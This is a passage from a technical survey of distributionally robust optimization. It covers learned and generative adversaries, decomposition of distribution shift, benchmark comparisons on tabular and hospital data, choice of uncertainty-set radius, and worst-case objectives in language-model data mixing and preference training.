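| ERM | 0.867 | 0.790 | 0.674 |
| Chi-square set | 0.869 | 0.683 | 0.616 |
| Learned weights | 0.881 | 0.798 | 0.658 |

The gains over ERM are small. On Adult, the adversary also gave high weights to high earners whom the learner already classified correctly, so part of the gain may come from rebalancing the classes. On COMPAS, a linear model predicted race from the other data with only 61% accuracy, against 90% or more on the other two datasets. Lahoti and colleagues suggest this is why their method did not help on COMPAS. However, a model can also reach high accuracy by always guessing the largest group.

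### A language model as the adversary

In *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021) used a generative model, which assigns a probability to every possible example, as the adversary. In their method, parametric DRO, the uncertainty set contains every distribution that this model can express with some setting of its parameters ψ and whose KL divergence from P is below a limit. The shifts in the set therefore depend partly on the model's architecture. For text, they used a transformer language model that assigns a probability to a label followed by a sentence.

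Training two networks directly against each other is unstable, so Michel and colleagues changed the procedure in four ways.

A classifier that trained on sentences written by the adversary would learn from nonsense whenever the adversary wrote badly. They use real training examples instead and give example z the weight

q_ψ(z) / q₀(z)

where q_ψ is the adversary and q₀ is the same language model fitted to the training data beforehand. A review with probability 10⁻⁴⁰ under q₀ and 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰ under q_ψ gets a weight of 3. The adversary starts as a copy of q₀, so the first step is the same as in ERM.

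Keeping a language model inside a KL ball would require a difficult projection after every update, so Michel and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty at a fixed temperature τ. If q₀ is close to P, the ideal adversary for the penalized problem is exponential tilting, which weights each example in proportion to e^(ℓ/τ). The language model must approximate this adversary as closely as its architecture allows.

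The natural measure of closeness is the KL divergence of q_ψ from the tilted distribution. Minimizing it requires sampling from the adversary, which gives very noisy gradients, and also requires the unknown density of P. Reversing the two arguments removes both problems. The adversary then minimizes

−E_P[(e^(ℓ/τ)/Z) · log q_ψ(z)]

where Z is the average of e^(ℓ/τ). This is ordinary language-model training with extra weight on the examples that the classifier gets wrong.

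The last change is to average Z over several recent batches, which reduces the bias of a single-batch estimate.

Reversing the KL divergence changes how the adversary weights groups. Suppose it can only change the shares of two groups, one with losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 and the other with losses of 0.3 and 1.2. At a temperature τ of 0.5, the original objective raises the second group's share from 40% to 68%, and the reversed one raises it to 75%. A group's new share depends on its average loss under the original objective and on its average e^(ℓ/τ) under the reversed one, so a single large loss counts for more after the reversal. If the loss of 1.2 comes from a wrong label, that error increases the weight of the whole group.

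The changes make training more stable. In a test with two groups of points, one 50 times as common as the other, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 49.8%. The unmodified game diverged, and average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 50.0%. Adding an explicit KL limit gave a worst-group accuracy of 58.4%, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points across runs. Using the penalty and the reversed objective together gave 64.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

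### Film reviews with a misleading phrase

For a harder test, Michel and colleagues built BiasedSST from a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. They added "so," to the start of 95% of the negative reviews and 5% of the positive ones. The added word doesn't change what a review means, but a classifier that used only this word would be right 95% of the time. The four groups are defined by a review's label and whether "so," was added.

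| Method | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.2% | 95.1% |
| Topic CVaR | 5.2% | 95.0% |
| Unrestricted KL ball | 28.1% | 92.5% |
| Learned adversary | 35.0% | 84.2% |
| Known groups | 67.7% | 77.9% |

ERM scores about as well as a classifier that uses only the phrase "so," would. Topic CVaR, which reweights clusters of sentences with similar words, barely helps. Its topics don't depend on the labels, so giving more weight to sentences with the phrase mostly adds negative reviews, which the classifier already gets right. A language model conditioned on the label can instead raise the probability of "so," in positive reviews.

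The learned adversary's seven-point lead over the KL ball is uncertain, because its results varied between runs with a standard deviation of nine points. Its average accuracy is also eight points lower. Worst-group accuracy rose to 43.7% when Michel and colleagues replaced the transformer adversary with a weaker one, a small recurrent network whose perplexity was more than four times as high.

### Choosing a model with stored adversaries

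Worst-group accuracy rises and falls during training, so Michel and colleagues need a rule for choosing which version of the classifier to keep. They save the adversary at regular intervals, compute each version's weighted validation loss under every saved adversary, and keep the version whose largest loss is lowest. Choosing by average validation accuracy would favour a version that relies on the phrase.

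The penalty doesn't strictly limit the adversaries, so this procedure discards any whose estimated KL divergence exceeds log 10. An adversary that spread all its weight evenly over a tenth of the validation data would be exactly at the limit. A version that uses less memory stores only each adversary's weights on the validation examples and the best classifier so far.

In a study on BiasedSST, choosing models by average accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy of 0%. The less compute-intensive version of the stored-adversary rule gave 32.2%, and choosing with known groups gave 51.0%. The stored adversaries therefore recover much of the benefit of group labels, but the rule cannot detect a failure on a group that no adversary emphasized during training.

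The same rule chose the models in two experiments on detecting toxic tweets. Each group combined a tweet's label with the variety of English that an automatic classifier assigned to it. On a dataset of 25,000 tweets, the learned adversary raised worst-group accuracy from 53.2% under ERM to 69.1%, with no loss of average accuracy. On a dataset of 100,000 tweets, it raised worst-group accuracy from 19.6% to 30.3%, and average accuracy fell by less than two points. The KL ball gave worst-group accuracies of 54.1% on the smaller dataset and 17.5% on the larger one.

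These results are better evidence of practical value than those on BiasedSST, because nobody deliberately added the pattern to the data. But when Michel and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to choose among ERM models, ERM reached 34.1% on the larger dataset, more than the learned adversary had reached without group labels. When they used group labels to choose among the learned adversary's models too, it reached 47.6%.

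### Learning the density ratio directly

A generative adversary must compute exact probabilities, which is slow for text and proved prohibitively slow for images. But training the classifier requires only the ratio of two probabilities, so Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig trained a network to output that ratio directly in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (2022). Any network that produces a single score f for each example can be used, including a copy of the classifier with a different last layer.

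Density ratios must average 1, but enforcing this on the full dataset would require a score for every example at every step. Michel and colleagues normalize within each batch, giving example i the weight

e^(fᵢ) / (e^(f₁) + … + e^(fₘ))

where m is the batch size. The adversary raises the weighted loss minus a KL penalty, while the classifier lowers the weighted loss, and both take one gradient step per batch.

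Small batches weaken this adversary, as they do adversaries that follow a formula. On BiasedSST, worst-group accuracy rose from 37.5% with batches of 4 to 44.2% with batches of 64. ERM scored 33.0% in this test, compared with 2.2% in the main comparison. Michel and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it could come from a different rule for choosing the model.

In the main comparison on BiasedSST, the new method had a worst-group accuracy of 50.7%, compared with 35.0% for the generative adversary, and an average accuracy of 86.6%, compared with 84.2%. The table shows worst-group accuracy on three other datasets. In Waterbirds, the task is to classify the bird in a photograph as a land bird or a water bird, and most of the birds appear against a matching background.

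| Method | Toxic tweets (100,000) | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 19.6% | 68.3% | 40.3% |
| CVaR | 11.2% | 44.7% | 36.0% |
| KL ball | 17.5% | 72.2% | 43.3% |
| Learned ratio | 53.5% | 73.5% | 55.8% |
| Known groups | 55.2% | 85.6% | 89.2% |

On the tweets, the method nearly matches training with known groups, but its average accuracy is five points lower than ERM's. On Waterbirds, it beats the KL ball by less than the variation between runs. On CelebA, it closes less than a third of the gap between ERM and training with known groups.

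The main drawback is having to train a second network, the adversary, alongside the classifier. If the two are the same size, each step requires roughly twice the computation. Michel and colleagues used a smaller adversary for the tweets to save time.

### Why the adversary does not chase every error

The learned ratio is less sensitive to wrong labels than the KL ball. Michel's doctoral thesis, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, describes a test on BiasedSST that replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones, about half of which were still correct. Average accuracy fell from 88.0% to 75.9% with the learned ratio and from 83.1% to 57.2% with the KL ball. The test used one setting for each method, and the KL radius of 1 was large enough to put all the weight on any 37% of the data, so a smaller ball might have lost less accuracy. Worst-group accuracy, which the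 method is meant to protect, also fell with the learned ratio.

A possible explanation is that the learned adversary identified positive reviews with the misleading phrase better than loss did. These reviews make up 2.5% of the training data. Early in training, they were 9% of the validation examples in the top tenth by loss, but 26% of those in the top tenth by the adversary's weights. Many of the other high-loss reviews were just hard to classify.

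Limited capacity cannot fully explain this, because a large network could, with enough training, memorize individual examples and reproduce the weights of the KL ball. Michel and colleagues suggest that the adversary never gets that far because the classifier keeps changing. In a small test, they let the adversary take extra steps between classifier updates. Worst-group accuracy fell, and it fell more with larger adversaries. This was partly because training was unstable. Even a linear adversary failed to converge with 100 steps per classifier update.

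The settings of the earlier generative adversary support the same conclusion. Its temperature, which is supposed to control the size of the uncertainty set, was usually 0.01. At that value, an extra 0.1 of loss multiplies an example's target weight by about 22,000. Changing the temperature tenfold in either direction had little effect, but changing the adversary's learning rate tenfold cut worst-group validation accuracy from 45% to below 30%.

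A learned adversary makes the assumption about deployment hard to state. A modeller who uses topic CVaR can list the topics whose shares may change, but with a learned adversary, the shifts that training covers depend on the architecture, any pretraining, the learning rate and the number of steps. Whether the adversary would find the rarely seen hospital depends on how easily it can distinguish that hospital's X-rays from the others, which the modeller may not know in advance.

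*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) makes part of the assumption explicit. The modeller chooses a prior over weighting functions, and the adversary may use only those with a short description relative to that prior. The adversary can then raise the weight of a group defined by a simple rule, but not of mislabelled examples that have nothing in common. It also cannot raise the weight of a real group that only a complicated rule can identify.

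### Generators that produce new data

All these adversaries reweight existing examples. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2026) uses a generative model to supply new ones. Its uncertainty set contains the models that can still reconstruct the training data well, for example from noisy copies. A low reconstruction loss limits KL(P‖Q), where Q is the model's distribution, and this direction of the divergence allows Q to put probability on unobserved points.

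That divergence limits how much probability the model can move away from the training data, but not where that probability goes, so only the generator's structure keeps the new examples realistic.

Zhang, Li and Jin (2026), in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, added a limit on how far the adversary's distribution can be from the starting one. Their method, Generative DRO, starts from a pretrained model that generates possible outcomes for the current situation, such as tomorrow's demand given recent sales. The method needs only samples from this model, so the model can be a closed commercial system. The adversary is a second generator, and the Sinkhorn divergence between its samples and the pretrained model's samples must stay below a radius ρ.

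The Sinkhorn divergence is a smoothed relative of the squared Wasserstein distance. Let T(P, Q) be the lowest total of the transport cost and ε times a penalty, where the penalty is the KL divergence of the transport plan from one that pairs points independently. The divergence is

S(P, Q) = T(P, Q) − ½T(P, P) − ½T(Q, Q)

The last two terms make the divergence zero when P = Q. The divergence changes smoothly as the samples move, so gradients can pass through it to the adversary's parameters. The algorithm trains the adversary to increase the loss minus a multiplier times the divergence, and it increases the multiplier whenever the divergence exceeds ρ.

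If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, the adversary can change any decision's expected loss on M samples by at most L√(ρ + ε log M). Zhang and colleagues also prove a convergence result for convex decision problems, but it assumes that the algorithm finds the best adversary at each step, which gradient ascent cannot guarantee. Even under that assumption, the error can be as large as 2L√(ρ + ε log M). Ignoring the adversary and optimizing on the original samples has the same guarantee, so the evidence for the method's benefit comes from its experiments.

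The first is a simulated inventory problem with 20 products, in which a tenth of situations carry a risk of unusual demand. In those situations, the original generator's orders cost 22.6 more on average than those of a seller who knew the true distribution. Generative DRO reduced this regret to 9.0, compared with 15.9 for Wen and Yang's method and 18.4 for a Wasserstein adversary that moves the samples freely. The total cost fell by only 2.5%, from 537 to 523. On real retail sales, Generative DRO had the lowest average cost, 2.2% below the original generator's and 0.8% below the Wasserstein adversary's.

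The second problem is a robot that must cross a space with pedestrians. An existing network, SocialGAN, predicts the pedestrians' paths, and the robot chooses its route before they move. Zhang and colleagues chose 200 tasks in which the straight route looked dangerous:

| Method | Collisions | Near misses | Arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original predictions | 22 | 106 | 200 |
| KL reweighting | 14 | 90 | 200 |
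| Free Wasserstein moves | 34 | 72 | 142 |
| Generative DRO | 11 | 55 | 195 |

The Wasserstein adversary can bend the predicted paths into routes that people don't walk, and the robot takes poor routes to avoid them. Generative DRO tests only paths that its generator can produce. It has just three fewer collisions than KL reweighting, and the 200 tasks come from only 50 scenes, but the drop in near misses is substantial. The restriction helps as long as the generator can imitate how real pedestrians move. If nobody ran for a bus in the generator's training scenes, small changes to its parameters may never produce such a path, and the robot would be unprepared for one.

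## 2021 onward: comparisons on real shifts and the choice of set and radius

In many of the experiments so far, researchers built the shift themselves or tested on the groups the method was meant to protect. The largest comparison on naturally occurring shifts is less favourable to DRO. In a 2025 revision of their study of tabular data, Liu and colleagues tested 45 methods, including ERM and many forms of DRO, on 172 pairs of training and deployment distributions from eight datasets. Across about 90,000 configurations, the robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and how its settings were tuned mattered more than the uncertainty set or its radius.

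Most of the shifts in the study were conditional shifts.

### Splitting a drop in performance

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) developed the method behind this finding. In one of its examples, a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia is 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Accuracy may be lower in Maryland because it has more people whose employment is hard to predict, or because people with the same recorded characteristics have different chances of being employed in the two states. Reweighting the West Virginia data could help in the first case, while the second may require new labels or features.

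Labels can be compared only for inputs that occur in both places. The method, called DISDE, therefore uses a shared distribution S of inputs, with a density proportional to

p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where p and q are the input densities in training and deployment. Let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's average loss at input x under the training and deployment labels. The increase in loss from P to Q is the sum of three terms:

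- E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], the effect of moving from the training inputs to the shared ones;
- E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P], the effect of conditional shift;
- E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], the effect of moving from the shared inputs to the deployment ones.

Suppose young people make up 80% of the training data and 20% of the deployment data, so S gives the young and the old equal weight. The loss on the young is 0.1 in both datasets, and the loss on the old is 0.3 in training and 0.4 in deployment. The average loss then rises from 0.14 to 0.34. The three terms are 0.06, 0.05 and 0.09. Input shift accounts for the first and third, a total of 0.15, and conditional shift accounts for the second.

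In practice, the weights for S come from a classifier trained to distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs. The modeller also needs enough labelled deployment data to evaluate the model, but not enough to train a new one. The split depends somewhat on the choice of S. In the example, measuring conditional shift on the deployment inputs rather than on S would give 0.08. Cai and colleagues tried several shared distributions and reached similar conclusions with each.

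### Census and traffic data

In the original 2023 version of their study, Liu and colleagues applied DISDE to 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. Conditional shift caused more than half of the drop in 87% of them. The table shows seven selected pairs, the first six with natural shifts and the last with the age shift the researchers constructed. The fourth column shows how well a model's training-domain accuracy predicts its deployment accuracy, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

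| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to conditional shift | R² | DRO competitive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 | No |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 | Yes |
| Taxi trip time, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 | No |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 | No |
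| Public health insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 | No |
| Income, young to old | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 | Yes |

The DRO methods used CVaR and chi-square sets, with and without outlier trimming, and one used labelled groups. The type of shift does not predict where they did well. They were competitive on two of the three shifts with the largest conditional share and on the pure input shift.

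The ranking also reflects the type of model. The DRO methods trained neural networks, while many of their competitors used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and tends to do well on tabular data. Tree-based models had competitive deployment accuracy in six of the seven settings, but they lost about as much accuracy as other models did. Their advantage therefore seems to come from a better fit to the training distribution. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows on Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) had already compared 340,000 configurations and found that tree-based models compare well with robust and fairness methods on small groups.

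*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reports a much tighter relation between training-domain and deployment accuracy. Across 15 tasks and 19 types of model, including DRO, training-domain accuracy and the change in label proportions together explain 99% of the variance in deployment accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' data, training-domain accuracy was a good guide only when inputs accounted for most of the shift. A practitioner who expects that kind of shift can pick the model with the highest training-domain accuracy, but this is unreliable under a strong conditional shift.

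Popular tests of robustness can leave robust training little to improve. Liu and colleagues trained models on the largest demographic group in Adult, COMPAS and similar datasets and tested them on the smallest. On the smallest group, these models did almost as well as the best model for that group.

A missing feature can also cause a conditional shift. Between California and Puerto Rico, the relation between characteristics and income changed most for college graduates in fields such as business and education. Liu and colleagues suspected that language mattered in these jobs, so they added each person's English proficiency from the census records, which reduced the drop in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same feature did not help in South Dakota, so a modeller needs some idea of what differs in the place where the model will be used.

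### Hospital patients

Robust training also gave disappointing results in medicine, where the relevant groups are often recorded. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built five prediction tasks from three collections of hospital records, the largest covering 212,140 Stanford patients. The models predicted death in hospital, stays of at least a week, readmission within 30 days and, in two collections, death in intensive care. The researchers grouped patients by age, sex, or race and ethnicity.

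They compared ERM on all patients with separate models for each group, balanced sampling, selecting the model that did best on its worst group, and five versions of DRO whose adversary changes the shares of the recorded groups. ERM on all patients was the best choice overall and for nearly every group. For predicting deaths at Stanford, DRO's only gain was a small improvement in the accuracy of predicted risks for patients aged 75 to 90. For predicting readmission, no method improved on ERM. The other methods also usually did better than DRO.

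A group may have a high loss only because the outcome is more common in it. About 4.1% of Stanford patients aged 75 to 90 died in hospital, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 45. A model that assigned each patient the rate for their age group would have an average logistic loss of 0.17 on the older group and 0.04 on the younger one. An adversary that compares raw losses therefore puts more weight on the older group even if the model predicts equally well for both. One of the five versions subtracts this baseline, much as topic CVaR subtracts the unavoidable loss of each topic, but it did not generally beat ERM either.

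The comparison slightly favours ERM, because the DRO runs reused the network size and learning rate that worked best for ERM. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, so the study measures how well the methods protect groups but doesn't test transfer to a new hospital. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that helping a particular group may require more data from it or more informative features, which fits the result on English proficiency.

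### Choosing a radius

A modeller can choose the smallest radius for which the set contains P with a probability of, say, 95%. This requires independent examples from P and some knowledge of its tails. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) compares this rule with conformal prediction, which uses the ranks of past values to set a threshold that a new value will rarely exceed. A more cautious conformal threshold uses a higher-ranked value, which can be much larger when the tail is heavy. The Wasserstein radius instead adds a margin to the threshold that is similar in size whether the tail is light or heavy.

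Confidence-based radii for Wasserstein sets shrink very slowly in high dimensions. Fang et al. (2026) try to avoid this problem in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics* by using a distance tailored to the decision. A more basic limitation is that a set containing California's distribution with 95% confidence may still exclude Puerto Rico's.

To protect groups, the modeller can use CVaR with α set to the smallest share that a relevant group may have. This rule requires a good guess at that share, and it fails if the group's own outcomes change in deployment.

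Cross-validation needs no data beyond the training set, but it accounts only for sampling error. For the shift from California to Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues also selected models by their performance on the worst subgroup in California and by the performance gap between subgroups. Neither rule did noticeably better than selecting by average accuracy.

Past shifts between sites or years are more informative about deployment. For example, a hospital could measure the distance from its own data to the data of nine other hospitals and use the largest distance as its radius. If a new hospital is as typical as those nine, it has a 10% chance of lying even farther away. With 19 hospitals instead of nine, the chance falls to 5%. The rule fails if the new hospital differs systematically from the others, or if the samples are too small to measure the distances well.

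A radius based on the average distance to the sources can exclude some of them. *Multi-Source Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Graph Learning* (2026) measures the spread of several source distributions around their Wasserstein barycentre, the distribution with the smallest average squared distance to them. Suppose the distributions of a blood value at three hospitals differ only in their means, which are 4, 5 and 9. The barycentre has mean 6, so the hospitals are at distances 2, 1 and 3 from it, and the spread, the root mean square of these distances, is √(14/3), or about 2.2. A set with this radius around the barycentre would exclude the third hospital.

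Two methods listed on the preprint site Optimization Online learn both the centre and the radius of a Wasserstein set without data from the target. One treats the sources and the target as independent draws from a common population of distributions. The other also uses evidence about which distributions the set should exclude.

The last option is to collect a few labelled examples from the target. Liu and colleagues found that using such data to choose the settings notably improved the DRO methods. But with 250 examples, the standard error of an accuracy of 75% is 2.7 points, so small differences between radii are hard to detect. The modeller could also train on the new examples. In the Puerto Rican case, adding 250 examples from the region of the data with the largest conditional shift improved accuracy more than adding 250 random ones.

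Some recent methods learn the radius from data. In *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), both the radius and the transport cost depend on the current context, so the set could widen before a storm, for instance. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves that the usual guarantee still holds if the learned radius is large enough. If the learned set contains the true distribution 80% of the time, the worst-case loss is a valid bound at least 80% of the time. The modeller has to establish the 80% figure separately from the theorem.

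### Equal radii, opposite rankings

A radius means little without the set it applies to. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two risk models using five test patients. Model A has the five losses from the earlier examples (0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.2), which average 0.4. Its loss can rise by at most 1 for each unit of change in the inputs. Model B has a loss of 0.5 on every patient, but it relies heavily on one laboratory measurement, so its loss can rise by up to 3 per unit. Assume both losses can keep rising at these rates far from the data.

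With a chi-square set of radius 0.1, which allows only reweighting, the worst-case loss of A is about 0.58, as before, and that of B stays at 0.5. With a Wasserstein set of radius 0.1, the adversary can change the measurements, and the worst-case losses are

- 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.5 for A;
- 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 for B.

B does better under the chi-square set, and A does better under the Wasserstein set. B is the better choice if patients like the fifth become twice as common in deployment, but A is probably better if the hospital replaces its laboratory equipment and the readings drift.

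The Wasserstein radius also depends on the units of measurement. If the hospital records the same inputs in units ten times as large, each change is numerically a tenth as large, so a radius of 0.1 allows ten times as much real change. *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning* (2025) deals with the same problem when an algorithm learns the distance, since the radius has to change with the distance for the statistical guarantee to remain valid.

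### Giving each region its own budget

A smaller radius makes a set less conservative, but it can exclude plausible distributions along with implausible ones. Several recent methods change the shape of the set instead. *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Papagoudis and Boskos, 2026) divides the data space into regions and limits the transport cost of the probability that starts in each one. The dual form then has a separate multiplier for each region instead of a single λ.

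The test places two fire stations in a long, narrow city. Each station serves its own zone and is judged by its average distance to incidents there. With an ordinary Wasserstein ball, the adversary can use its whole budget on changes that affect one zone, even though sampling error is usually spread across the city. At a confidence level of 70%, the ordinary ball needed a radius of 0.319, while the three regional budgets were 0.100, 0.195 and 0.109. The regional budgets add up to more than the single radius, but the adversary can't use them all in one region.

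In 100 trials with 100 incidents each, the regional budgets led to a lower true cost 93% of the time for one station and 68% for the other. The simulation favoured the method because Papagoudis and Boskos calibrated the budgets on a narrow family of distributions that included the true one. They leave finite-sample guarantees to future work. The regions also address uneven sampling error, and a real change could well be concentrated in one district.

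### Using evidence about the target

A second dataset can also rule out distributions. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (2024) builds one ball around the training data and another around related data, such as synthetic or external records, and keeps only the distributions that lie in both. Suppose average demand is 10 in the training data and 15 in the related data, and the balls have radii of 3 and 4. Any distribution in both balls has a mean between 11 and 13, while the first ball alone allows means from 7 to 13. The method consistently outperformed its benchmarks on real datasets. The second radius must be large enough to cover the difference between the two populations, or the intersection may exclude the true distribution. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) is more general and can combine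 Wasserstein, divergence and moment sets.

A modeller who knows the direction in which a population is likely to change can build the uncertainty set around it. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) studies where to run experiments so that the results apply to a later population. Along a chosen direction, its adversary can either shift the sites' characteristics, to represent gradual drift, or tilt the sites' weights, to represent selection bias. The method compared well with existing ones under such shifts, but the planner has to supply the direction.

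Cai, Jiang and Li (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization*, instead use the density ratio between the training and test environments. Their experiments suggest that this helps avoid overly conservative decisions, but obtaining the ratio requires data or assumptions about the test environment.

### Between a believed distribution and the worst case

*On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity* (2024) lets the modeller keep some trust in the empirical distribution. In the simplest version, the adversary controls only a share θ of the probability, and the rest follows the empirical distribution. The objective is then

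(1 − θ) · average loss + θ · worst-case loss

Setting θ = 0 gives ERM, and θ = 1 gives DRO. At ICCOPT's *Distributionally Robust Optimization (DRO) I* (2025) session, Man Yiu Tsang said the approach can also produce an unbiased estimate of the best achievable expected loss. ERM tends to underestimate this value because it fits the decision to the sample, while DRO with a large uncertainty set overestimates it, so an intermediate θ can balance the two errors.

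In the hospital example with a chi-square radius of 0.5, model A's worst-case loss is about 0.80, twice its average loss, while model B's stays at 0.5. The two models tie at θ = 0.25, so A is the better choice for a hospital that assigns the adversary a probability below 0.25. Choosing θ to make the estimate unbiased corrects only for sampling error.

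## 2023 onward: worst-case objectives in language model training

Developers train a language model in stages, and the adversary changes something different at each stage. In pretraining, it changes the mix of text sources. When the model learns from human preferences, it changes whose comparisons count or which prompts appear. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, it changes the mix of tasks.

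### A worst case over text sources

Pretraining data come from different sources, or domains, such as web pages, code and Wikipedia. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) chooses the proportions of these domains with a form of DRO. Its uncertainty set contains every mixture of the domains, so it needs no radius. The text within each domain stays the same, as in topic CVaR.

DoReMi also follows topic CVaR in correcting for how hard each domain is to predict. It compares excess losses, where the excess is the model's loss minus that of a reference model. With Lᵢ for the average loss per token on domain i and αᵢ for the domain's share, the objective is

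min over θ of max over α of the sum over i of αᵢ · [Lᵢ(θ) − Lᵢ(reference)]

Excess loss resembles regret, except that the comparison is with one model trained on one mixture, which need not be the best available model for any domain. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on an initial mixture.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, on batches with equal shares of every domain. At each step, multiply each domain's weight by e^(excess loss), rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and blend in 0.1% of the uniform mixture. Scale each domain's part of the gradient by its weight.
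3. Average the weights over all steps, discard both small models, and train a large model in the ordinary way on data with those proportions.

Suppose the proxy has a loss of 3.2 on books and 2.9 on web text, and the reference model has 3.1 and 2.4. The excess losses are 0.1 and 0.5. Starting from equal weights, one update gives web text about 60%, although books have the higher raw loss. (The algorithm also sets the excess to zero on any token where the proxy does better than the reference. If the proxy is worse by 1 on one token and better by 1 on the next, the average difference is zero but the excess counts as 0.5, so a domain can gain weight just because the two models disagree about it.)

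Xie and colleagues used small models with 280 million parameters to choose the training data mixture for a model with 8 billion. On The Pile, a text collection with 22 domains, their method raised the share of the main web collection from 11% to 61% and cut that of medical papers from PubMed Central from 11% to 0.5%. The large model matched the baseline's accuracy on five tasks, such as answering trivia questions, after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000, and finished 6.5 percentage points ahead. Choosing the weights took 8% of the computation needed to train the large model. Its loss was lower than the baseline's in all 22 domains, even those whose share had been cut. On a second dataset, with eight domains, one round of the method brought no clear gain. A second round, which used a reference model trained with the first round's weights, performed as well as proportions that other developers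 had tuned on the test tasks.

These are good results for a way of choosing data. They are weaker evidence for worst-case training, because the proxy is the only model that trains on the worst-case objective. The next table compares it with ordinary models of the same size:

| Training | Average loss, 280M | Worst domain, 280M | Average loss, 1B | Worst domain, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, default mixture | 2.32 | 2.39 | 1.87 | 1.94 |
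| Proxy, worst-case objective | 2.27 | 2.33 | 2.02 | 2.11 |
| Ordinary, DoReMi mixture | 2.13 | 2.19 | 1.83 | 1.92 |

With a billion parameters, the proxy does worse than the baseline in every domain, including the worst one, even though it was trained to minimize worst-case loss. Xie and colleagues suspect that the optimizer is the cause, because the proxy rescales its loss while the final model trains on resampled data. The larger proxy also favoured a different web collection, so the weights depend on the proxy as well as on the data. The trivia tasks are not mixtures of the 22 domains, so the objective does not guarantee performance on them.

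### Later ways to choose the mixture

Automatic mixing soon looked less reliable when tested against simple baselines. *Aioli* (2024) compared several methods on six combinations of text sources, using models with 160 million parameters. Each existing method did worse than equal shares of every source on at least one combination, by up to 6.9 points of perplexity, despite using extra training runs. *Aioli*'s own method, which adjusts the proportions during training, did better than equal shares on all six, but by only 0.27 points on average.

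Results also depend on how domains are defined. *R&B* (2025) regrouped instruction data by meaning before mixing, which lowered the loss of most mixing methods by 5% to 8% on one dataset. Xie and colleagues had defined domains by the source of the text but suspected that finer domains might work better, and this result supports that idea.

Other methods choose the training mixture without an adversary. RegMix, as *GEM* (2026) describes it, trains small models on many candidate mixtures, fits a regression that predicts a score such as validation loss from the proportions, and uses the mixtures with the best predicted scores. *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) searches repeatedly over mixtures of text clusters and uses DoReMi and RegMix as baselines. These methods require the developer to choose validation data that reflects what the model should be good at, and a developer who can do that has little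 reason to prepare for the worst mixture.

Worst-case mixing is still used in robotics, where *ProMix* (2026) applied the proxy-and-reference approach to data from many kinds of robot. Its average success rate was 76.2%, 7.8 points above uniform mixing. It also scored 1.4 points above Re-Mix, an earlier mixing method for robot data, though the confidence intervals overlapped. ProMix's search used about a tenth as much compute as Re-Mix's.

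### Whose preferences

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model preferred. Its loss is −log σ(βh), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) and β is a constant. The term h is the log ratio of the preferred response's probability under the model to its probability under a frozen reference model, minus the same log ratio for the rejected response.

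Averaging the DPO loss over all comparisons favours the annotators who supplied the most. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) instead minimize the largest average loss of any annotator group. As in DoReMi, the adversary can choose any mixture of the groups, and each group's weight grows exponentially with its accumulated loss.

They trained Gemma-2B, which has 2 billion parameters, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The preferred response was a country's most common answer, and the rejected one was another option chosen at random. Over five runs, training with a squared-loss variant of the method led to lower loss and higher accuracy for the country where the model did worst than training with the same loss but no adversary. It also narrowed the gap between countries.

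The evaluation used the same five countries, so the uncertainty set contains the exact shift being tested. But each prompt names the country, so a model with enough capacity can learn every country's opinions without trading one off against another. The adversary then mainly determines which country gets more training. Ramesh and colleagues concede that their method has no significant advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty.

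### Which prompts

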